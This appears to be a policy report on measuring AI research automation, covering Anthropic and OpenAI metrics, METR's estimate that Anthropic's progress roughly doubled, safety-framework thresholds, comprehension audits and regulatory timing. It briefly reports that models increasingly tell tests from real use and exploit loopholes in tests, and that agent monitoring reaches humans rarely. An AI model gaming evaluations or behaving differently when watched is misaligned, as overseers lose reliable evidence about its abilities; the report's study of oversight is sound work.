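Many of these signposts appear in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), which proposes 14 metrics for companies, governments and outside researchers to track. The CSET workshop on automated AI research produced a similar list. Toner and colleagues marked only three of its indicators as both especially valuable and easy to collect: the length of tasks AI can complete, measurements of progress in AI research, and the impressions of researchers at AI companies.

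### How much of the work does AI do?

As of May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The figure counts lines of production code that the company can trace to Claude. Anthropic's leaders have also given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code.

This share can give little further warning because it is already above 80% and can't rise much further, whatever happens to research. It is also only loosely related to the speed of research. A post from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, included a guess that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, since AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code with little value. Researchers also do much besides coding. If writing code takes 30% of a researcher's time and AI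 makes it instant, research goes only about 1.4 times as fast, because the other 70% takes as long as before.

Anthropic has since tried to measure research as well as code. In September 2026 it published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much of the work AI does, how well people oversee it, and where computing power goes. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the data, the company drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, internal messages and other documents. Claude studied how much AI contributed to different kinds of task, and a separate Claude model graded them on Epoch AI's six-level scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

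Claude "led" about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes the definition of leading as "completing most of the task end to end from a high-level ask" while a person supervises, corrects and approves. Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work but did none of it fully autonomously.

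The rise from 1% to 26% in six months is striking, but part of it may be due to the threshold for counting Claude as leading a task. If Claude was already close to leading many of the tasks it collaborated on, a modest improvement could have pushed them all past that threshold at once. It is also unclear from the figure whether Claude led the tasks that hold research back. Since Claude models did the grading, an outside check would be valuable. Anthropic plans to embed independent evaluators who can monitor metrics like this one.

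OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) instead measures how long the company's AI agents run. An agent is a model that works through a task by itself, using tools such as a code editor. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* converts this to 24.8 hours of agent running time per eight-hour human day, including agents that run in parallel and those launched by other agents.

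That number measures effort, so it rises when an agent spends a night on a dead end and falls when a better agent finishes in half the time. A company could easily inflate it by leaving agents running. The count of human researchers is also imprecise, since OpenAI includes everyone in its research organisation, even some people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

OpenAI's figures on what the agents do are more useful. In August, high-level planning was still a very small fraction of their output. On tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of the agents' successes over six months needed at least one human intervention. If agents began to plan research and rarely needed help, that would be better evidence that acceleration was approaching than a further rise in running time.

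### Where do the researchers' time and the money go?

As AI takes over research, people will probably spend less time doing it and more time directing and checking it. Chan and colleagues suggest measuring this with software that sorts what is on researchers' screens into activities such as writing code, designing experiments and reviewing AI's output. Unlike benchmarks, this would show what happens in real work. But researchers also change how they spend their time when their company changes its priorities, and the software can't record ideas they have away from their screens.

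OpenAI has seen a change of this kind without tracking anyone's time. Several teams used to hold office hours to help researchers who had trouble with their experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding sessions.

Spending is easier to measure because companies already keep accounts. Chan and colleagues propose reporting computing costs as a share of all research spending. A company that spends $8 billion on computing and $2 billion on staff and everything else has a share of 80%. The share rises if AI replaces people, but it also rises if the company pays for a larger training run or chip prices go up.

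It helps to separate the computing power companies use for training from what they use to run models for their own staff. If that internal use grows much faster than customers' use, ordinary business growth is unlikely to explain it. OpenAI's 100-fold rise in the share of research computing used for internal coding is therefore worth watching, although coding is only part of research.

Layoffs would be a poor early sign. As long as AI can do most tasks but not all, the people who do the rest become more valuable, so companies may hire more of them. Toner and colleagues add that if automation moved quickly, AI could sideline researchers before companies adjusted their hiring and firing.

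Almost all of this information belongs to the companies. Chan and colleagues rate data on computing use as highly sensitive because competitors could learn a lot from it. They suggest that governments collect it confidentially, perhaps as industry-wide totals. Companies may also understate how much they have automated if they fear government intervention. The think tank IFP wants companies to publish information about automation trends, and OpenAI says the law should require companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement.

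Toner and colleagues warn that strict disclosure rules might give company lawyers more control over what officials hear. Some CSET workshop participants with government experience thought companies were quite willing to share information informally.

### Can AI solve research problems it has not seen?

Toner and colleagues rank the skills that AI research requires, starting with engineering, then running experiments, coming up with ideas, and finally setting the direction of research. AI can't fully automate research until it has the last skill, and evidence about that skill may not appear until shortly before AI acquires it. In the meantime, officials can watch how quickly AI advances from one skill to the next.

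AI models improved quickly at the more basic tasks. On SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix real software faults, scores rose from low single digits to near the maximum in two years. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether they can reproduce the results of published papers, scores rose from about 20% to near the maximum in 15 months.

Anthropic also gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make the code faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the original code is, so the 52-fold result doesn't mean Anthropic can train its real models 52 times as fast.

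The evidence on ideas is more mixed. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of agents an open problem in AI safety, how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap was closed between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using about $18,000 of computing and 800 hours of combined work. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the agents' solution did not transfer cleanly to models as large as the ones Anthropic sells.

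Anthropic also tested research judgement on 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn. It showed models the work up to that point and asked them for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. On 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, models did better only about 20% of the time.

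An independent evaluation suggests that AI research is not yet fully automated. From August to October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's research using internal data, test scores for unreleased models and interviews with staff. According to Globaia, METR found that AI mainly helped researchers and could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, although researchers described "signs of life".

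Few tests cover the higher-level parts of research. In January 2026, Toner and colleagues knew of several benchmarks for engineering and a few for running experiments, but none for coming up with ideas or setting the direction of research.

A realistic test at that level would need code, data and records of past experiments like those inside a company. Companies keep theirs private, and models may have trained on whatever is public. If a model may have already seen the answers, nobody can tell how much of a good score reflects skill, so testers need a steady supply of unpublished problems. A company could also publish only its successes, which is another reason for outsiders to run the tests.

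Chan and colleagues also suggest comparing people working alone, AI working alone, and the two together. If adding a person to the AI no longer improved the results across many kinds of research, full automation would be close. These trials are expensive because testers have to recruit skilled researchers and give every team the same tasks.

Even a good test may give regulators little warning. If AI learns to invent methods about as fast as it learned to reproduce papers, it could go from failing most attempts to passing nearly all of them in a little over a year. Officials who need 24 months to change a rule would have to start while the models are still failing most attempts.

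### Have the algorithms or the models sped up?

Algorithmic progress is the most direct evidence that the feedback between better software and faster research has begun. Chan and colleagues would measure it by how much less computing power developers need each year to reach the same performance. If reaching a given test score takes half as much computing power as it did last year, efficiency has doubled.

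A company can see such gains before it has trained and released a model that uses them, perhaps a few months before everyone else. Outsiders have to use finished models to estimate the gains. A precise estimate can require training extra models that the company would never sell.

Larger training runs can also look like better algorithms. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison in which the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in small training runs, but 26 times as efficient in runs that used 30 times as much computing. A company that discovered nothing new but trained bigger models could therefore appear to be making faster algorithmic progress.

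Overall capability growth has already produced a false alarm of this sort. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capability index began rising 90% faster in April 2024. METR's time horizons showed a 40% acceleration from October that year. Both changes roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models. AI research automation is an unlikely cause, since Claude was still writing only a few per cent of Anthropic's merged code in early 2025.

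A company's own index can mislead as well. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, points out that Anthropic may work harder on the benchmarks it uses internally, which would raise its models' scores compared with Epoch AI's independent tests.

### Why company thresholds may trip too late

The leading companies have written AI research automation into their safety frameworks, the documents that set out when they will add protections. Chan and colleagues describe the thresholds as they stood in March 2026:

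- **Anthropic** asks whether progress has become fast enough to fit "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year".
- **OpenAI** sets its "High" level at a model that helps every researcher as much as a very capable mid-career research engineer would, compared with 2024.
- **Google DeepMind** recommends high security for models that could significantly accelerate AI development.

OpenAI's threshold could give the earliest warning, because it depends on how useful a model is to each researcher, and useful assistants should arrive before progress speeds up. It could also be met long before any acceleration, or without one. Google DeepMind's threshold covers what a model could do, so the company can in principle apply it before using the model for research. But people can disagree about what "significantly" means.

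Anthropic's threshold is based on results, which makes it more meaningful but also means it gives a later warning. It requires the rate of progress to double because of AI. Without that attribution, the threshold would be close to useless, because the industry's pace has already almost doubled on one measure. Time horizons once doubled every seven months and now double about every 3.6 months, for reasons that include reasoning models.

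But attributing a speedup to AI requires Anthropic to estimate how fast it would have moved without AI, which nobody can observe. In August 2026 Anthropic judged that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). METR later estimated that progress there had roughly doubled, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. According to Globaia, METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speedup, again with substantial uncertainty. With a range that wide, Anthropic could pass the twofold threshold without anyone being sure.

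It also takes time to notice that the pace has doubled. Suppose time horizons had been doubling every four months and began to double every two. After six months, they would have grown eightfold instead of 2.8-fold. The faster figure is only 2.8 times the slower one, a difference that would still fit within the error METR reported for Claude Opus 4.6. Measuring several models would settle the question sooner, but companies have to build and test them first.

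The larger difficulty is how quickly research could speed up after the threshold. If research consists of tasks done one after another, and AI makes a share *s* of the work instant, research goes 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast. It is twice as fast when *s* is 50%, four times as fast at 75%, and ten times as fast at 90%. If AI took over another tenth of the original work every two months, the pace would go from double to tenfold in eight months. A shortage of chips would probably keep the actual speedup much smaller, but a regulator who began work when the pace had doubled would still have little time.

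Progress could also stay below the threshold until very late. Chan and colleagues describe a company that has automated nearly everything except one task, such as choosing the direction of research. The speed at which people do that task limits overall progress, which barely accelerates. Automating that last task would speed up research a great deal but barely change most of the metrics. A threshold based on overall progress would give no warning, while a test of AI's ability to choose research directions might.

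Some researchers doubt that anyone can write a good threshold. Bodkin and colleagues quote a participant in a survey of 25 AI researchers who thought that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less it has to do with the danger people worry about.

### Do people still understand the research?

Staff who no longer understand what AI is building may not notice when its research speeds up or goes wrong. At Anthropic, people already see only a small part of what agents do. IT之家 reports that the company's monitoring flags about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work for further checks each week, and about 50 of those go to a person. Anthropic also says human code review has become a bottleneck.

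Bodkin and colleagues looked for signs of declining attention in public AI software projects, where anyone can see how people review proposed changes. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before AI agents were widely used, with the period up to June 2026. Reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code fell by 64% on changes with signs of AI use and by 54% on changes without them. Yet people still formally reviewed about 80% of the changes without signs of AI use, the same as before.

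Reviewers kept approving code but wrote much less about it. They may have understood less of it, but contributors were also submitting far more code, and some of the changes in the "no AI" group may have come from AI that the researchers couldn't detect. Frontier companies may also review their private code quite differently. Comment counts are therefore useful for deciding where to look, but too ambiguous to act on alone.

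Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits to test understanding directly. Auditors with long-term access to a company would choose a piece of research, study it, and call in the people responsible for it at short notice. In a meeting of about 90 minutes, they would explain how they designed the work, why they made the main decisions, and what the results showed. They could use AI to find and display files but not to answer questions. They would not have to explain why a model behaves as it does, since nobody in the field can fully explain that.

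At least one person must be able to answer questions about each important aspect of the work, and the auditors then give a pass, a conditional pass or a fail. Besides providing information, the audit would pause any release that depends on the work if the result is a fail. This gives staff a stronger reason to hide what they don't know. Bodkin and colleagues try to counter this by forbidding the company to punish individuals and by giving people too little time to cram.

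The number of audits a company needs depends on how common failures are. If a share *f* of all projects would fail, the chance that *n* random audits catch at least one is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. When a quarter of projects would fail, 17 audits give a 99% chance. When one in 20 would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. Random checks are therefore much better at finding a widespread loss of understanding than an early one. Auditors could improve their odds by choosing projects that people seem to have reviewed little.

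Comprehension audits are still a proposal, and nobody knows whether two auditors would give the same team the same grade. The suggested pilot would run 22 audits at one company over three months. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that the pilot would take about 1,000 hours of auditor time and 150 hours of staff time, not counting the work of giving the auditors access.

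## How much has AI already sped up AI research?

Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast in October 2026 as before October 2025, and AI was probably the main reason. The estimate comes from METR, whose staff spent 11 weeks studying the company. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't properly check the result. Five days after METR published the estimate, Anthropic told investors that it had met its own threshold for AI-driven acceleration, a judgment based on what it expects from future models.

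### What METR saw inside Anthropic

Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to go public. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that until then most details about AI's risks had come from AI companies themselves.

METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to its study of Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

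The most valuable data covered models that Anthropic had not released. METR learned when each model became available to most employees, so it could put unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones. But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models. Anthropic could also refuse individual requests, and midway through it dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and making models more capable.

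METR disclosed two possible sources of bias. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also noted that it could lose access in future if it criticised a company's redactions.

### How firm is the twofold estimate?

METR compared the pace since October 2025 with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025. Its main measure was Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index.

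| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's index, other methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, using all its evidence | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range in the second row comes mostly from assumptions about how difficulty is spread across the benchmark tasks. A model that suddenly solves many of the hardest tasks has improved only a little if those tasks are about equally hard, but a lot if each is much harder than the last. Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well, so the scores alone aren't enough to establish that the pace doubled.

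METR offers two explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later speedup. Or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, which would make the combined figure less reliable. A third possibility is that other companies sped up less.

A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the speedup look larger than it was. Epoch AI dated an earlier acceleration across the industry to April 2024, close to the start of METR's comparison period. If Anthropic took longer than its rivals to benefit from the methods behind that acceleration, some of its recent progress was catching up to them.

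Public models show less of a speedup. From those models alone, one could argue that there was a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and no other change of pace. Mowshowitz reports that adding the recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to about 1.9. Adding them also made a lasting change look more plausible than a one-time jump.

This limits what a regulator can learn from an index of public models. Epoch AI's test for acceleration normally uses each released model that beats all earlier ones. Epoch AI also tries other selections, such as the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Such a test can't include models that companies keep to themselves, and it would average out a speedup at one company. Steady progress on Epoch AI's index would therefore be compatible with METR's finding.

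### How much of the speedup did AI cause?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. In the spring, *Over eight months of progress in two* could not test from the outside whether unusually large training runs explained the gains, because it found no reliable compute estimates.

It is hard to separate AI's effect from that of other causes. METR thinks factors besides AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but it subjectively estimates that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Anthropic's own staff disagreed about the causes. One researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but with AI's help they now try far more ideas.

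If Anthropic's pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace would have reached 1.2 times its old level without AI. AI then raised it from 1.2 to 2, a speedup of about 1.7 times rather than 2.

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

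All of this evidence comes from well-specified tasks that a tester can grade. METR is uncertain how performance on such tasks relates to wider real-world ability. Anthropic is also running out of benchmark tasks that its best models can't solve. Later in November, Kinniment and colleagues found that the research abilities of public models were becoming harder to measure too.

### Who can check the evidence?

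Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public. It removed METR's estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. METR could still state its main conclusions and disclose which ones relied on redacted evidence.

Anthropic said it made the redactions because the information could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive. The concern is reasonable, since publishing a better training method would speed up everyone who copied it, but it is a weaker reason to withhold the evidence from a government office that could keep it confidential. Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain the full report, by subpoena if necessary.

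Seeing the evidence might not settle the question. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it. A second group with the same access could reach a different figure, and it would be useful to know if it did. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams.

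### Did Anthropic cross its own threshold?

METR had doubts about Anthropic's evidence well before the autumn. In February 2026, Anthropic argued in a risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey with coarse answer options, and had counted one missing response as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

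METR accepted the conclusion largely because of evidence from after the model's release, including METR's own tests. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report depended substantially on non-public evidence, such as Anthropic's internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR recommended that Anthropic report more indicators that change early.

By August, the main question had become partial acceleration of AI research. In its public risk report, Anthropic judged that AI had sped up research by less than a factor of two. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company had become less confident in this judgement because its most concrete tests no longer measured further improvement.

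The private version was less reassuring. Brinsa reports that it put Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup just below two. Anthropic reportedly thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. The difference between 1.97 and two is tiny compared with the uncertainty, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

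METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. It also finds it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold, though most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

Anthropic then changed its position quickly in the documents it filed for its share offering. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares three versions:

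- **26 October:** Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards.
- **2 November:** It added that this had already happened in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
- **10 November:** It had determined that it met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

On 9 November Anthropic had also judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. That judgment is compatible with the other statement, which is about the company's overall progress rather than a single model.

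Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she bases this on METR's two main findings, that the pace of progress had doubled and that AI was probably sustaining the faster pace.

The answer depends partly on what current progress is compared with. Cotra asks whether it is twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much. According to Zinner, Anthropic's policy also compares progress with what the company would expect without significant help from AI. On METR's central figures, progress is about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without that help. The ratio would reach two if AI caused all of the acceleration, or if the overall pace had risen by more than METR's central estimate.

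Anthropic could avoid this dispute because its policy lets it declare the threshold met when it expects a doubling. Relying on expectations is sensible for a warning, since benchmark scores rise only after the research behind them is finished, but it makes the decision harder to check. The 10 November filing doesn't specify the future models, how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, or when it expects it.

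### From twice the progress to ten times the researcher

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up Anthropic's researchers far more, perhaps tenfold.

First, a model's capability depends on both software and training compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, software must provide the whole speedup. Suppose each used to supply one unit of progress a year. For the total to double from two units to four while compute still supplies one, software must supply three, which is three times its old rate. If software used to supply two-thirds of the total, it needs to progress only 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about the doubling and AI's share of it.

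Second, researchers need computing power for experiments as well as their own labour. Cotra assumes that research output is proportional to the square root of each. If experiment compute hasn't grown faster than before, labour must rise by the square of the software speedup, or four to nine times.

Third, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. More hiring and compute made up for this at the old pace, but they are not growing fast enough to make up for it at the new pace. AI's help therefore has to keep increasing just to maintain the faster pace. Cotra estimates that after several months the necessary speedup would be around ten times, but considers a much higher or lower figure plausible.

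The result is very sensitive to the starting figure. The table applies the first two steps to METR's estimates, assuming that software and compute previously contributed equally and that AI caused the whole speedup.

| Overall speedup | Software speedup | Researcher speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 1.9 times | 2.8 times | 7.8 times |
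| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times |
| 3 times | 5 times | 25 times |

The second assumption matters just as much. A threefold software speedup would require researchers to be 5.2 times as fast if labour had twice the weight of computing power, and 27 times as fast if it had half the weight. With a σ of 0.5 in Whitfill and Wu's model, extra labour can at most double research effort, so a threefold software speedup would be impossible without more computing power or more efficient experiments.

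Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure in informal Slack polls, estimating on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. Cotra finds the match surprisingly good, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Staff voted with emoji reactions, and someone who sets up an experiment 12 times as fast may still have to wait just as long for the result.

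Code output suggests a lower minimum. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) put that figure into several standard economic models, and all implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. The result assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before and that AI doesn't write longer code for the same job. Other staff at METR, where Kwa works, disagree with the conclusion.

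A tenfold speedup would mean that each researcher did ten days' work in one day, with thinking and meetings sped up as much as everything else. That would speed up research much more than having ten times as many staff, who would duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called even a fourfold speedup of this kind very unlikely.

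Cotra's calculation is best read as a warning that a modest overall figure can hide a much larger change in how people work. The tenfold figure is too uncertain for a regulator to use as a trigger. Officials could also infer little from it about the next year unless they knew whether computing power would start to limit research.

### How late was the warning?

If Anthropic crossed its threshold by 15 July, as METR thinks plausible, the public learned of that possibility 113 days later. At the latest pace, the length of tasks AI can complete doubles in about that time. METR published only a week after finishing its work at Anthropic, so faster writing would have saved little time. An evaluator already inside the company in July could have given the warning much earlier.

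METR's visit also depended on an invitation from Anthropic, which collected most of the data. Outsiders had no comparable assessment of other developers, so they could not tell whether Anthropic was unusual.

The threshold comes from Anthropic's own policy, and meeting it did not oblige any government to act. Once the threshold is met, the company plans to record all critical AI development work and use AI to look for security threats from both people and AI systems. It also plans to do more security research, systematically test whether its models behave as intended, and produce risk reports with outside review.

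None of those plans requires Anthropic to slow down. On 12 September, while METR's assessment was under way, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow the pace of capability improvements. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the October filing as ruling out a slowdown by Anthropic alone. In that reading, the company's core business plan depends on AI improving AI, and it expects to lose to rivals if it fails at this. The policy also makes stricter recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic does not commit to following them alone.

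Anthropic wrote in the 10 November filing that it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold and would report further. Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

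## Could gradual regulation survive a capability jump?

Gradual regulation could probably survive a capability jump if the harm depends on many organisations adopting AI, because adoption takes years and regulators can act while it happens. Job losses are the clearest case. Slow adoption gives much less protection against cyberattacks, and almost none against a model that causes harm inside the company that built it.

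### Why effects can lag behind capability

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for slow effects in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed society enormously, but over decades. Researchers first invent a method, such as large language models. Companies then turn it into products, and people and organisations gradually learn to use them.

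Electricity hardly affected productivity figures for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners who electrified gained little until they rearranged whole buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and supervised workers.

Products take longer to develop when mistakes do serious damage. The game-playing program AlphaZero learned by playing against itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice and correction, but the process took more than two decades because developers could not let the cars crash thousands of times on public roads.

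Suppose an insurer could replace most of its claims staff in six years. Models will be good enough in one year, a software company will then need a year to build the product, and the insurer will need another four years to reorganise. If a capability jump made models good enough tomorrow, the change would still take five years. A regulator that takes two years to respond would have three years to spare. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think their argument holds "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up".

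Slow adoption also gives regulators more places to act. An insurance regulator can require insurers to have a person hear appeals against rejected claims, and that rule would still make sense after several generations of AI models.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) put more weight on fast progress than before. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take recursive self-improvement seriously, but they still expect human and organisational change to set the pace of AI's effects. In medicine, for example, AI may find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials take years. They see resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, as the most neglected defence against AI risks, and want to make it central.

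The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes this view. It predicts that recursive self-improvement will begin within two to ten years and produce models so capable that today's judgements about what AI can't do will no longer matter. Such models might greatly shorten adoption. An insurer would have less to reorganise if an AI system could learn its unwritten habits in a day, and a new insurer built around AI would have nothing to reorganise. But even these models could not shorten a trial that has to follow patients for two years.

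Some of the delay also comes from regulation. Drug trials are slow partly because the law demands strong evidence of safety. Kapoor and colleagues want to speed up drug testing, which could save many lives, but removing such obstacles also leaves a government less time to respond to mistakes.

### Is adoption really slow?

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that AI had spread faster than the personal computer, with at least 700 million people using leading AI systems every week. More than half the population used AI in some countries, but the share was probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

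In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to the comparison with computers. They argued that a personal computer was expensive, while anyone can try a chatbot for almost nothing, and that the comparison ignores how many hours people spend using each. The objection is fair because someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe once a week hasn't changed how they work.

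Critical infrastructure is a harder case for them, because they expect organisations to adopt AI especially slowly where failures are dangerous. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) find that AI is rapidly becoming core to how US critical infrastructure functions, and that adoption is moving faster than the ability to guard against the risks. If operators adopt AI before they can use it safely, regulators lose the time that slower, more cautious adoption would have given them.

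The slow-adoption argument therefore still assumes gradual change, but in adoption rather than capability. This is probably an improvement, because officials can survey hospitals and power companies more easily than they can observe what happens inside an AI developer. They would still need to check that adoption is as slow as they think.

### What does it cost to act too early?

A government that acts before it understands a technology may regulate the wrong danger. In The Regulatory Review, Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser recall that in the early days of steam trains, authorities worried that passengers would suffocate at more than 20 miles an hour and neglected the far greater danger of exploding boilers.

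Early rules can also lock in categories that stop making sense. *AI as Normal Technology* gives the example of a law that labels all AI in insurance "high-risk". The law would cover both a program that decides whether to pay a claim and one that only turns scanned forms into text. Risk may vary more between tasks within insurance than average risk varies between insurance and another industry.

Restrictions can also keep useful technology from the public. The US government once limited exports of encryption software and proposed that it always have a way to read private messages. Courts and later administrations rolled back these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Kapoor and colleagues see a similar loss in resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

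Early rules may also protect the companies they were meant to control. If developers need a licence to build powerful models, the largest can afford the lawyers and testing, while smaller rivals may give up. Narayanan and Kapoor add that if thousands of products then depend on the same few models, one flaw could affect them all, as when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. The licensed companies would also have a reason to oppose any later repeal of the rule.

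But waiting can also leave governments with bad rules. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, warns that if serious harms arrive before officials have prepared, public pressure could produce crude measures such as a ban on AI data centres. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser compare waiting for certainty with letting pollution run its course before starting to clean up.

### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities improve rapidly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may expose society to serious harm.

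More than 100 experts contributed to the assessment, with advice from nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. It makes no policy recommendations and does not predict which path AI will take. According to the assessment, by 2030 progress could plausibly slow or stop, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically, for instance if AI speeds up AI research.

The document also illustrates how quickly evidence ages. When it came out in February 2026, it described AI agents as able to reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By April, according to Todd's review of forecasts, the leading models had reached three hours at an 80% success rate. (The two figures are comparable only if "reliably" means something close to 80%.)

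A capability jump makes the dilemma worse because research on harm still takes about as long as before. Suppose officials commission a 12-month study of whether criminals benefit from current models. If capabilities jumped eightfold one month after the study began, its findings would cover models that criminals no longer use, and studying the new models would take another year.

Testing models before release would help officials act before harm occurs, but Bengio and colleagues report that such tests have become less dependable. Models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. A dangerous ability could therefore go unnoticed until after release.

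Some policies avoid much of the dilemma because they are useful under almost any forecast. A duty to report incidents, for example, produces evidence while restricting very little. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to judge every AI policy partly by how much it helps them learn. They also prefer policies that remain helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them turn out wrong.

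### Which harms have to wait for adoption?

Slow adoption can give a regulator time, but how much depends on who has to adopt AI before anyone gets hurt. The delays in the table are rough judgements.

| Harm | Who has to adopt AI | Delay between capability and harm | What a regulator can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widespread job losses | Thousands of employers | Probably years | Employment figures, surveys of companies |
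| AI-assisted cyberattacks | One attacker | Days or weeks after getting access to a model | Mostly attacks that have already happened |
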